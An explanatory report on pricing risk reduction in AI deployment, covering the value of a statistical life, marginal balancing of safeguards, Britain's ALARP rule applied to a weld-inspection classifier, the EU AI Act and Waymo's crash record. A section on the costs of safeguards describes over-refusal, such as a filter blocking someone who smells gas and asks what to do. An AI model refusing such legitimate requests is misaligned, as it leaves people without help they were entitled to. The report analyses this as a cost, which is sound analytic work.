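# Putting a Price on Risk Reduction in AI Deployment Decisions

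## How a price is put on reducing risk

Cost-benefit analysis of safety compares what a protective measure costs with the harm it should prevent. Governments use it to decide on crash barriers, factory rules, medicines and limits on air pollution, because money spent on one of these cannot be used to save lives through another. AI developers face a similar decision each time they release a product. They can add safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk of a deployed AI system, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a monitor that looks for misuse, another round of tests or a delay. Every safeguard costs something, and some risk remains however many a developer adds. A developer that stops adding safeguards accepts this residual risk, and so puts a price on reducing it further, even if nobody at the company has written down a number.

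### The value of a statistical life

Where the harm in question is death, economists usually express the price as the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is what a group would pay in total for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard in the coming year. On average, one of them will die. If each would pay $100 to remove the hazard, the group as a whole would pay $10 million, and the VSL is $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk gives the same answer:

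VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up for a stated reduction in risk, here $100.

Each of the 100,000 people in this example has valued a very small change in their own chances, and nobody knows which of them the measure will save, so no named person has been given a price. UK bodies call a similar figure the value of preventing a fatality. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging spending and regulation, states that it "is not the value of a life". Officials are not to use it in emergencies or rescues, where the people in danger are known. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) likewise rules out using it for decisions about a specific, known individual or for compensation claims. The figure also can't be applied unchanged to large risks,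 since somebody who pays $100 to escape a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not accept certain death for $10 million.

The Treasury puts a monetary value on reducing risk, despite the many warnings the figure needs, because an appraisal without one treats human safety as worth nothing. If an analyst counts the cost of a crash barrier but not the lives it would save, the appraisal will favour not building it.

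### Wages, purchases and surveys

No one sells a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the risk of death directly, so researchers have to infer its price. Most American estimates start from wages. Dangerous jobs should pay more than safe ones that are otherwise alike, and the extra pay shows what workers want in return for the extra risk. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, call this wage difference the most enduring measure of how people make decisions about their own safety. To estimate it, researchers use data on many workers to measure how much pay rises with a job's fatality rate, controlling for schooling, experience and similar factors.

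In a newspaper example, employers must pay lumberjacks an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them, which gives a VSL of $1 million. The blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) quotes the example to reject it. It relies on the economist Peter Dorman, who disputes that workers get higher wages for higher risk, an assumption the method depends on. A worker who does not know the risk cannot bargain over it, and a worker with no other offer may take a dangerous job at poor pay. Dangerous jobs also differ from safe ones in noise, hours, union membership and much else, and a researcher who fails to separate these out will attribute their effects on wages to risk. Even a perfect wage study would describe only people who work. Viscusi points out that regulators often have to value risks to children and old people, for whom there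 are no wages to observe.

A second kind of evidence comes from what people pay for smoke alarms, helmets and safer cars, which gives some indication of what the protection is worth to them. *Revisiting the Environmental Protection Agency's Value of a Statistical Life* cites a 2012 study in which Chris Rohlfs, Ryan Sullivan and Thomas Kniesner used US air-bag regulations as a natural experiment. Purchase evidence has weaknesses similar to those of the wage studies. Buyers may badly misjudge how much a product protects them, and a safer car is often also larger and more comfortable. The price of a cheap product also shows only the minimum that its protection is worth to the buyer, since a family that pays $20 for a smoke alarm might have been willing to pay $200.

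The remaining method is a survey in which researchers describe a risk and a way of reducing it, and respondents state what they would pay. Surveys can cover any hazard and any age group, including hazards that have no related market, but people are bad at answering the questions. Many respondents will give much the same amount for a reduction of 1 in 100,000 as for one of 5 in 100,000. If that amount is $100, the first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second a VSL of $2 million. The Green Book warns that survey responses are often biased or inconsistent, and tells officials to rely on them only where robust evidence from behaviour is lacking.

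In *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2020) traced Britain's official value of a prevented fatality to a 1990s survey of a very small sample of the British public. They also found published estimates of the value of one extra year of life ranging from £216 to £230,113. They concluded that existing studies could not provide a reliable British figure and that only a new survey would, because the UK had no suitable data on behaviour. Their preferred design breaks the question into easier steps, such as a money question and a gamble between health outcomes, and then chains the answers together. They concede that chaining may magnify the vagueness of each answer.

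### The figures in official use

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version in force since March 2026, sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024 and $9.1 million for 2012. The department has used the same method throughout, adjusting the 2012 figure for inflation and real income growth on the reasoning that richer people pay more for safety.

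HM Treasury directs officials to the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), a set of appraisal values last updated in November 2026, for the value of a prevented fatality. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, publishes its own figures in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, also updated in November 2026. It puts the cost to society of a death at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost, a monetary estimate of the lost life itself, and the rest is financial, such as lost output, legal work and insurance. British values for road deaths are made up of similar parts. Transport Scotland's *Collision Costs* lists lost output, medical costs and a human cost, which is based on willingness to pay and covers pain, grief and the lost enjoyment of life.

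At any recent exchange rate, the American VSL is several times the British figure. Americans are richer on average, but not several times richer, and much of the gap probably comes from method, since the US relies on wage studies and Britain on a small survey.

Health officials often count years of life instead of deaths. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in perfect health, so two people who each gain a year at half quality gain one QALY between them. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options* (2025) describes how the health department used this figure to value the benefits of raising the legal age for buying tobacco at £417 million. NICE, the government body that decides which medicines the health service in England should fund, uses a lower limit,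 even after raising its standard threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY from April 2026.

American estimates of the value of a life year are far higher. In an October 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026), the economist W. Kip Viscusi put it at $600,000 to $800,000. He used fatality rates by industry and occupation and an interest rate of 3 percent. The interest rate matters because the VSL is a single sum covering many future years, and people may care less about distant years than about near ones. For a worker with 40 years left and a VSL of $14.2 million, each year is worth $355,000 if all years count equally. Discounting later years at 3 percent a year raises the value of a year lived now to about $614,000, and discounting at 10 percent raises it to about $1.45 million. Viscusi's estimate from wage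 data likewise more than doubles at 10 percent and falls substantially without discounting.

Life years also raise the question of whether a child's death should count for more than an adult's. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted a double value for children in 2024 and, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026), returned to a single value for all ages in February 2026. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) notes that VSL estimates depend on income, and that a study should therefore also set out who gains and who pays. For an AI developer with users in a hundred countries, a separate VSL for each country would justify stronger safeguards for Swiss users than for Kenyan ones, while a single VSL would ignore what people in each country would choose to spend on safety.

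Because the estimates vary so much, some economists doubt that the official numbers deserve their authority. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026), in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*, argue that taking the median of widely divergent studies creates an illusion of consensus. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a related complaint in January 2026, when it stopped putting money values on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It wrote that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision", according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). A spokesperson said the agency still considers the health effects, and the EPA has promised to resume valuing them in money once its models are good enough.

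Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had published ranges and confidence bounds for decades. They also note that the agency kept stating industry's costs in dollars, although those are uncertain too, and discussed that uncertainty in six lines. The agency had estimated that the 2024 particle standard would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and yield as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Hubbell and Krupnick have the stronger argument. Doubt about a benefit is a reason to show a wide range for it, and an analysis that states costs in dollars and benefits in words will tend to understate the benefits.

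### Marginal balancing

To decide how much to spend on safety, a decision-maker needs a rule as well as a VSL. Economists favour marginal balancing, which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost more than the expected harm it would prevent. If *s* is spending on safety and *H(s)* is the expected harm that remains, in money, the aim is to minimise the total, *s + H(s)*. When spending can rise smoothly, the total is smallest where the last dollar of spending removes one dollar of expected harm.

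In practice, developers choose among discrete safeguards and can't adjust risk continuously. In an example with invented figures, an AI assistant answers questions about home repairs, including wiring and gas boilers. Without safeguards, its bad advice would lead to 1.5 expected deaths a year. The developer has three safeguards to choose from and uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million.

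| Safeguard, in the order added | Cost per year | Expected deaths prevented per year | Value of harm avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on known dangerous requests | $1 million | 0.6 | $6 million | +$5 million |
| Second model that checks each answer | $3 million | 0.4 | $4 million | +$1 million |
| Human review of flagged answers | $5 million | 0.1 | $1 million | −$4 million |

The developer stops spending after the second model, having spent $4 million, and accepts a remaining risk of 0.5 expected deaths a year. Human review would reduce that to 0.4, but under the rule the developer does not buy it.

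All three safeguards together cost $9 million, or about $8.2 million per death prevented, and avoid $11 million of harm. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test, and a manager who looked only at the package would approve it. But the average hides the cost of adding human review last, which is $50 million per death prevented, because the other two safeguards prevent deaths at a much lower cost. A company can also make the opposite mistake and reject a whole safety programme because its average is poor, even though the first measure in it is a bargain.

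The order in which safeguards are added matters because their effects overlap. Human review prevents only 0.1 deaths in the table because the filter and the second model have already caught most of the bad answers. If the developer had started with human review, it might have prevented 0.7 deaths, worth $7 million against a cost of $5 million, and passed. The filter, added next, would prevent another 0.25 and also pass. The second model would then prevent only 0.15 more, worth $1.5 million against a cost of $3 million, and would fail. In this order the developer spends $6 million to prevent 0.95 deaths, compared with $4 million to prevent one death in the original order. It helps to start with the safeguard that reduces risk most per dollar and to recalculate after each addition. A developer should also be ready to remove an old safeguard when a newer one has made it redundant.

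The table also shows when the choice of VSL matters. The Green Book recommends calculating a switching value, the level at which a key assumption would change the decision. Human review is worth its cost only if the VSL is above $50 million, so a developer can reject it under any official figure. The filter costs about $1.7 million per death prevented and passes under both the American and the British figures. The second model costs $7.5 million per death prevented, so it passes at the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, which is based on wage studies, and fails at HSE's £2,264,000, which is based on a 1990s survey.

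### What a safeguard costs

The cost of reducing risk is harder to estimate for AI than for a crash barrier, because much of it never appears on an invoice. Computing costs do appear, such as the processors and electricity needed to run a second model that reads every answer, and they grow with use.

Slower answers take up users' time. If a check adds one second to each of 100 million answers a day, users together wait about 28,000 hours longer daily. At $10 an hour, that time is worth roughly $100 million a year, which could easily exceed the computing bill. Transport economists have long put a price on this kind of loss. The Green Book refers to an official value of travel time, based on what people would pay for a shorter journey. A developer could price waiting for an answer in the same way, though a second matters more in a live conversation than in a task that runs overnight.

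Over-refusal is a model's refusal of a legitimate request. A filter that blocks questions about gas leaks will stop some dangerous advice, but it will also block someone who smells gas at home and asks what to do. The cost of that refusal is the value of the answer to that person, minus the value of the next best source. This cost can include deaths, which should be counted at the same VSL as the deaths the filter prevents.

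Delaying a release means people lose what they would have gained from the product in the meantime. For example, another month of tests on a model that helps doctors read scans leaves patients without it for that month. Some safeguards also remove a function for as long as the product lasts, so users lose its benefits. These categories overlap, so an analyst has to take care to count each loss only once.

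If a customer whose question was refused gets an equally good answer from a rival, the developer loses revenue but society loses very little. The Green Book treats payments that only move money from one party to another as transfers and leaves them out of the social cost. The lost sale still counts in full in the company's own accounts.

### Harm that falls on others

That difference between the company's accounts and society's also affects how the company counts the benefits of reducing risk. Marginal balancing gives the right amount of safety only if whoever does it counts all the harm. HM Treasury's 2005 guidance lists this problem among its reasons for government to intervene: businesses leave the risks they create for other people out of their decisions, and they have less incentive to reduce a risk when others would receive part of the benefit. Economists call these effects on other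 people externalities.

By HSE's figures, a death at work costs society £2,264,000. The employer bears £111,200 of that, or about 5 percent, and the government bears £140,900. The rest, just over £2 million, falls on the worker who died and their family.

That share affects which safeguards in the table a developer buys. A developer who bears 5 percent of the harm from the home-repair assistant would save only $300,000 by buying the filter, which costs $1 million. That developer applies the rule correctly and installs no safeguards. One who bears half the harm buys the filter, which saves the company $3 million, but not the second model, which would save it only $2 million and costs $3 million. Both developers spend too little on safeguards. Lawsuits, regulation and the fear of a scandal all raise the share of the harm that reaches the company. For AI products, how much they raise it varies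 a great deal with the kind of harm and how easily it can be traced to its source.

Safeguards also burden people outside the company. When a model refuses a reasonable question, the user loses the answer and the company may lose nothing, especially if the user has already paid for the month. A developer can therefore spend too little of its own money on safeguards and rely too heavily on ones that use up its customers' time and patience. To apply marginal balancing honestly, a company has to count both the harm its AI does to outsiders and the burden its safeguards place on them, and it has little financial reason to do so unless someone makes it.

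Two other rules are alternatives to marginal balancing. Under the British rule of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), whoever creates a risk must reduce it further unless the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A risk threshold is a limit on probability and severity that a developer may not exceed, however large the benefit.

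## A weld-inspection model under the British ALARP rule

ALARP comes from British health and safety law and applies to anyone whose work puts people at risk. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 imposes duties "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test as ALARP. The meaning of the phrase goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave the risk alone only after showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so that the risk is insignificant by comparison.

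The regulator HSE explains in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff, that ALARP, unlike marginal balancing, starts from a presumption that the company must adopt the measure. As the duty-holder (whoever the law makes responsible for the risk), the company must prove gross disproportion to avoid adopting it. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't.

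### How gross is gross

For cases in between, inspectors use a disproportion factor:

Disproportion factor = cost per death prevented ÷ value of preventing a fatality

Neither the courts nor HSE has fixed the factor at which disproportion becomes gross, but HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis records some rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that the regulator gave to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Under these figures, a duty-holder should pay up to 3 times the value of the benefit to reduce risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high.

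Inspectors of refineries, chemical works and similar sites have their own version in HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (HID was the Hazardous Installations Directorate). They require any measure with a factor of 1 or less, "or even 2 or less", including where the risk is already close to negligible. They go up to 2 because estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a calculated 2 may not differ meaningfully from 1. Where the risk is almost too high to permit, they use a factor of at least 10.

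These factors would change some of the decisions about the home-repair assistant in the earlier example. For each death prevented, the second model costs about two and a half times HSE's figure for a death at work, at recent exchange rates. The developer would therefore still not have to pay for it with a factor of 2, which applies to a low risk to the public, but would have to with a factor of 10. Human review costs more than fifteen times HSE's figure, so the developer would not have to pay for it under any of the factors.

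HSE also limits what a duty-holder may count as a cost. If a measure saves money by reducing damage or lost production, the company must first deduct those savings from the cost, so the factor multiplies only the harm to people. The company can't count the price of a deluxe version where a standard one would do. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE's fullest account of its reasoning, also rules out considering whether the duty-holder can afford the measure, so that all firms compete on the same terms.

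### Limits and good practice

HSE combines the ALARP test with limits on the risk any one person may bear. It sorts risks into three regions by the yearly chance of death.

| Region | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable, if ALARP | Between the two limits | Between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million |

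The upper limit works as a risk threshold, above which HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, except in exceptional circumstances such as a rescue by the emergency services. HSE separately proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at once at a major industrial site should have an estimated frequency of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Below the lower limit, inspectors do not usually press for further risk reduction, though the legal duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable still applies.

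HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. In practice, therefore, most decisions depend on ALARP, and most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. Inspectors compare what a company does with good practice, the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law, and treat these as a minimum. A company that wants to do something else must show that its own method controls the risk at least as well. HSE states that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the sole argument for an ALARP decision and cannot undermine existing standards.

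When a new technology has no established good practice, HSE wants the duty-holder to follow existing practice where it applies, look for further measures, and compare the cost of each with the risk it removes. A formal cost-benefit analysis is most useful in this situation. Inspectors of major hazards also expect companies to adopt new technology that reduces risk unless they can show gross disproportion "unequivocally". The rule could therefore require a company to use an AI model, as well as stop it from using one.

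### The weld classifier

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to an AI model that inspects welds. Three of the five authors list HSE among their affiliations. Builders of pipelines, pressure vessels and offshore platforms X-ray some or all of their welds, and a trained inspector may spend several minutes on each image. A computer-vision model can do the job almost instantly and doesn't get tired. Earlier researchers had shown that such a model can classify these images, so the paper addresses the harder question of when a company should rely on one.

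The model is a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier. It sorts each radiograph into one of four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (gas pockets in the metal) or lack of penetration (weld metal that does not reach the full depth of the joint). Di Francesco and colleagues define its model risk as the expected cost of acting on its outputs. For a weld whose true state is *s*, this is

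R(s) = Σ C[d(o), s] × Pr(o | s)

where *o* is an output of the model, *d(o)* is the decision that follows from it, *C* is the cost of that decision given the weld's true state, and *Pr(o | s)* is the probability of the output. The sum runs over all four possible outputs. To get the risk for a whole project, an analyst weights each state by how common it is. A model whose outputs nobody uses has no model risk, whatever its accuracy.

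They compare three inspection methods. In manual inspection, a person looks at every image. In automated inspection, the company repairs whatever the model flags and leaves the rest. In the hybrid method, a person checks an image only if the model flags it for cracking or lack of penetration, the two more serious defects. The inputs are as follows.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Manual evaluation of one radiograph | £350 |
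| Repair of cracking | £1,000 |
| Repair of lack of penetration | £3,000 |
| Repair of porosity | £500 |
| Failure from unrepaired lack of penetration | Full failure cost |
| Failure from unrepaired cracking | Half the failure cost |
| Failure from unrepaired porosity | A tenth of the failure cost |

The full cost of a failure is uncertain. About three-quarters of failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost around £50,000. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and cost £240,000 on average. The mean cost across all failures is £97,500.

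To measure reliability, the researchers ran the model on 246 test radiographs. It raised a false alarm on 5 of the 77 sound welds. It classified 2 of the 64 cracked welds and 7 of the 45 porous ones as sound, and it caught all 60 cases of lack of penetration. The researchers then used a Bayesian analysis to calculate the expected costs per radiograph. This method starts from a prior assumption about the error rates and updates it with the test results.

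| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £92.55 | £43.82 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,155.79 | £3,440.96 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424.17 | £2,282.77 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,501.77 | £4,825.18 |

The hybrid method is cheapest for sound welds, because it avoids most of the inspectors' fees and catches some false alarms before they lead to needless repairs. Manual inspection is cheapest for every kind of defect. A company has to choose a method before it knows which welds are defective, so the best choice depends on the share of welds that are sound. Compared with manual inspection, the hybrid saves about £306 on each sound weld and costs about £1,666 more on each defective one, if the three defects are equally common. The hybrid therefore has the lowest expected cost when more than 84.5 percent of welds are sound. This threshold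 would be 82.4 percent if every defect were porosity and 87.2 percent if every defect were cracking.

The published test counts and prices reproduce the reported results to within a few pounds, except in the porosity row, where they give about £2,153 for automated inspection and £2,032 for the hybrid. With those values the break-even falls to 83.8 percent, which changes little.

### No misses in sixty

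In the row for lack of penetration, the model made no mistakes but still has an expected cost more than £1,100 higher than an inspector's. The difference arises because Di Francesco and colleagues use a uniform prior, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary test image to each of the four possible outcomes. Sixty real detections then become 61 correct answers out of 64, with one weld misread as cracked, one as porous and one as sound. The weld misread as sound gives the model a 1 in 64 chance of passing a dangerous weld. At a mean failure cost of £97,500, that chance adds about £1,523 to the expected cost.

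If the model really made no errors on these welds, automated inspection would cost £3,000 (the price of the repair), £350 less than manual inspection. So the ranking of the two methods depends on an error that nobody has observed.

Even so, the prior is more reasonable than assuming a miss rate of zero. Each miss costs far more than an inspector's fee, so automated inspection is cheaper than a perfect inspector only if the model misses fewer than about 1 in 270 of these welds. Sixty images can't establish a rate that low, because a model that missed 1 in 64 would still have a nearly 40 percent chance of getting through the test without a miss. A weaker prior, with half an imaginary image for each outcome, reduces the expected cost to about £3,770, which is still above £3,350. Under the original prior, the model would need about 271 detections in a row before automation became the cheaper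 choice. When a failure is rare and expensive, a small test with no misses provides little evidence, so the decision depends heavily on the analyst's prior.

The researchers also computed which pixels most influenced the model's classification of a weld with lack of penetration, and found that the model relied on the dark line where metal was missing, as an engineer would. When they adjusted the image until the model reclassified the weld as sound, some of the changes fell on the same dark regions. These results are some evidence that the model has learned the right feature, but they can't show whether its miss rate is 1 in 50 or 1 in 500.

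### The price of a failure

The break-even share is also sensitive to the cost of a failure. Di Francesco and colleagues treat risk as ALARP once further verification would cost more than its benefit, and they choose the inspection method with the lowest expected cost. Both rules amount to a disproportion factor of 1. HSE's major-hazard inspectors would require a measure whose cost equals its benefit, and probably one that costs twice its benefit. The paper's procedure is therefore marginal balancing, although its title and conclusions refer to ALARP.

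Applying a larger factor means multiplying the harm from failures by that factor before comparing the methods. The table shows the results for several factors, calculated from the published inputs.

| Failure cost multiplied by | Hybrid is cheaper than manual when the share of sound welds is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Less than 5% |
| 0.5 | About 70% |
| 1 | 84.5% |
| 2 | About 92% |
| 3 | About 94.5% |
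| 10 | About 98% |

With the factor of 3 that HSE's nuclear inspectors use for workers, a project in which 90 percent of welds are sound should keep its manual inspectors, whereas under the paper's rule it would replace them with the hybrid. This somewhat overstates the effect, because the factor applies only to harm to people, while a burst pipe also damages property, and Di Francesco and colleagues do not separate the two. Their average cost for a major failure, £240,000, is roughly a tenth of HSE's figure for a single death at work. It therefore covers about one death in every nine ruptures, or fewer if it includes any damage to equipment, which looks low for a pressure vessel in a busy plant.

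Another assumption has the opposite effect. The calculation charges the full failure cost for every missed defect, as if each were certain to fail. Many flawed welds probably hold for the life of the structure. If only one in ten failed, the failure cost would in effect fall to a tenth, and the first row of the table would apply, where the hybrid beats manual inspection on almost any mix of welds. A failure probability of one in ten and a disproportion factor of 10 would cancel out. According to the paper, its method can handle either change, but the 84.5 percent is only illustrative. A company would need its own estimate of how often missed defects lead to failure before using the method on a real project.

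### The perfect inspector

Di Francesco and colleagues assume that human inspectors never make a mistake. They describe this as unrealistic but adopt it because it sets the hardest benchmark for the model. The assumption also affects what the comparison can establish under ALARP.

Skilled inspection to recognised standards is existing good practice for critical welds. A company that wants to replace it must show HSE that the new method controls the risk at least as well, and no model can do that if the human inspector is assumed to be perfect. The hybrid misses more defects than manual inspection, and its only advantage is that it costs less. HSE's inspectors of major hazards rule out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option" in their guidance on ALARP decisions, and they describe any relaxation of existing controls as exceptional. On the paper's assumptions, then, an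 operator could not use the 84.5 percent result to justify dropping manual inspection, however many of its welds were sound.

The model may compare well with real inspectors. By the same Bayesian estimates, it misses about 1.6 percent of welds with lack of penetration, 4.4 percent of cracked welds and 16 percent of porous ones. If inspectors working long shifts miss more than that, the model controls the risk better and costs less. On cost alone, automated inspection would be better than manual inspection for lack of penetration once inspectors missed more than about 1 in 82 such welds. A company could measure how many its inspectors miss by giving them the same 246 images.

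If inspectors are assumed to be perfect, there is also no benefit in keeping them and running the model as a second reader, an option that a safety regulator would probably raise first. Suppose instead that an inspector misses 1 percent of welds with lack of penetration, and that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the inspector's. If a person looks again whenever the model reports a defect that the inspector did not see, this saves about £930 for each weld with lack of penetration and costs about £35 for each sound weld, in rechecks of false alarms. Using the model this way would reduce risk below the level of current good practice, and the operator would have to adopt it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

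### Paying to know more

More testing would narrow the uncertainty about the model's error rate, and decision theorists have a way to work out how much to spend on it. The value of information is the amount by which learning something before a decision lowers the expected cost of that decision. In the ideal case, where tests reveal the truth exactly,

Value of perfect information = lowest expected cost if choosing now − average of the lowest costs if choosing after learning the truth

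The value of a perfect test is an upper limit on what any real test is worth. Information is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. For sound welds its value is zero, because the hybrid remains the best choice whatever the results. Its value is highest for lack of penetration, where the costs of the three methods are closest together. Without further tests, the operator picks manual inspection, at £3,350 a weld. If tests showed a very low miss rate, the operator would switch to the model and save up to £350 a weld. Otherwise it would keep its inspectors. Di Francesco and colleagues average over all the possible miss rates and calculate that verification is worth up to £5,107 for a project with 100 radiographs that show lack of penetration, so the operator should decline any quote above that.

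That ceiling seems too high. The published inputs give about £3,300 if the operator learns only how reliable the model is. They give about £5,100 if the operator also learns in advance how much a failure would cost, which test radiographs cannot show. The unit is also awkward because nobody knows beforehand which welds lack penetration. If 84.5 percent of welds are sound and the three defects are equally common, a project would need about 1,900 radiographs to get 100 that show lack of penetration.

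A deeper problem is that the £5,107 does not pay for any reduction in risk. In this comparison the operator starts with inspectors who miss nothing. A favourable test of the model would lead it to dismiss them and accept a small risk to save their fees, and the £5,107 is what it should pay for the chance of that saving. A disproportion factor would lower the sum, because the model would have to meet a stricter standard before the switch was worthwhile. With a factor of 3 on the whole failure cost, the £3,300 falls to about £1,100. ALARP concerns how much a duty-holder must spend to reduce risk, so a limit on verification spending is relevant only when the test could lead to a safer method than the one already in use. Testing real inspectors, or the second-reader arrangement, would meet that condition.

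### Technical feasibility in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a differently worded standard for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include some safety components of regulated products. A weld classifier might qualify, depending on how its maker intends customers to use it. The European Commission's *Article 9*, in its consolidated text, requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article mentions neither cost nor gross disproportion.

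Suppose the maker of the weld classifier could halve its miss rate for lack of penetration by using more training images. On 100 welds with this defect, the improvement would avoid failures worth about £76,000 if inspection is automated. Under marginal balancing, the maker should spend up to roughly that sum. Under ALARP with a factor of 3, and with all the harm falling on people, the maker would have to spend up to about £228,000. Under a literal reading of technical feasibility, the maker would have to collect the images whatever they cost.

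Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, examined the Commission's original draft, which required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible". EU medical device law already used the same phrase, and in 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated it as equivalent to ALARP. Under the revised standard, manufacturers had to reduce every risk regardless of economic considerations. Certification bodies complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that a rule that excludes cost leads companies to hide their trade-offs. They suggested ALARP as a compromise for the AI Act, partly because its disproportion factor can rise with the size of the risk, which they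 thought suited AI's unlikely but very serious harms.

Legislators dropped "as far as possible" but did not adopt ALARP, and lawyers disagree about whether cost may now count. Those who would count it point to the change of wording and to other parts of the article, which covers only risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate and calls for "appropriate" measures and an "appropriate balance" in carrying them out. One of the Act's stated aims is also to support innovation, which would fit poorly with a duty to spend without limit. On the other side, the European Parliament proposed that residual risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the final text of that clause omits "reasonably". Ebers (2025), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the Act for having no risk-benefit analysis but argues that regulators have the tools to apply it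 in a more risk-based way. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, which works from the final text, favours controls in proportion to the risk in each scenario.

Cost probably does count under the article, at least through the word "acceptable". Another round of training or testing is always technically possible, so somebody has to decide when to stop. The article gives that person no number or factor to apply, and no rule about who bears the burden of proof. ALARP also leaves a lot to judgement, but a British duty-holder at least knows that a measure is compulsory if it costs no more than the harm it prevents, and that they must justify leaving out one that costs somewhat more.

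Providers have some time before the matter reaches a court. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. The delay came partly because Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025, for the technical standards that providers could follow to show compliance.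 By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still drafting the rest.

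## Self-driving cars and how much safer than a human they must be

The weld calculation depended on an error rate that 60 test images were too few to establish. Driverless cars have a much longer record, and no other AI product has harm data as good. US operators must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The largest operator, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, also publishes its mileage.

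### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first three rows below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

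| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

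The benchmark starts from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. The company's researchers count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes by nearly half, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without that last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82.

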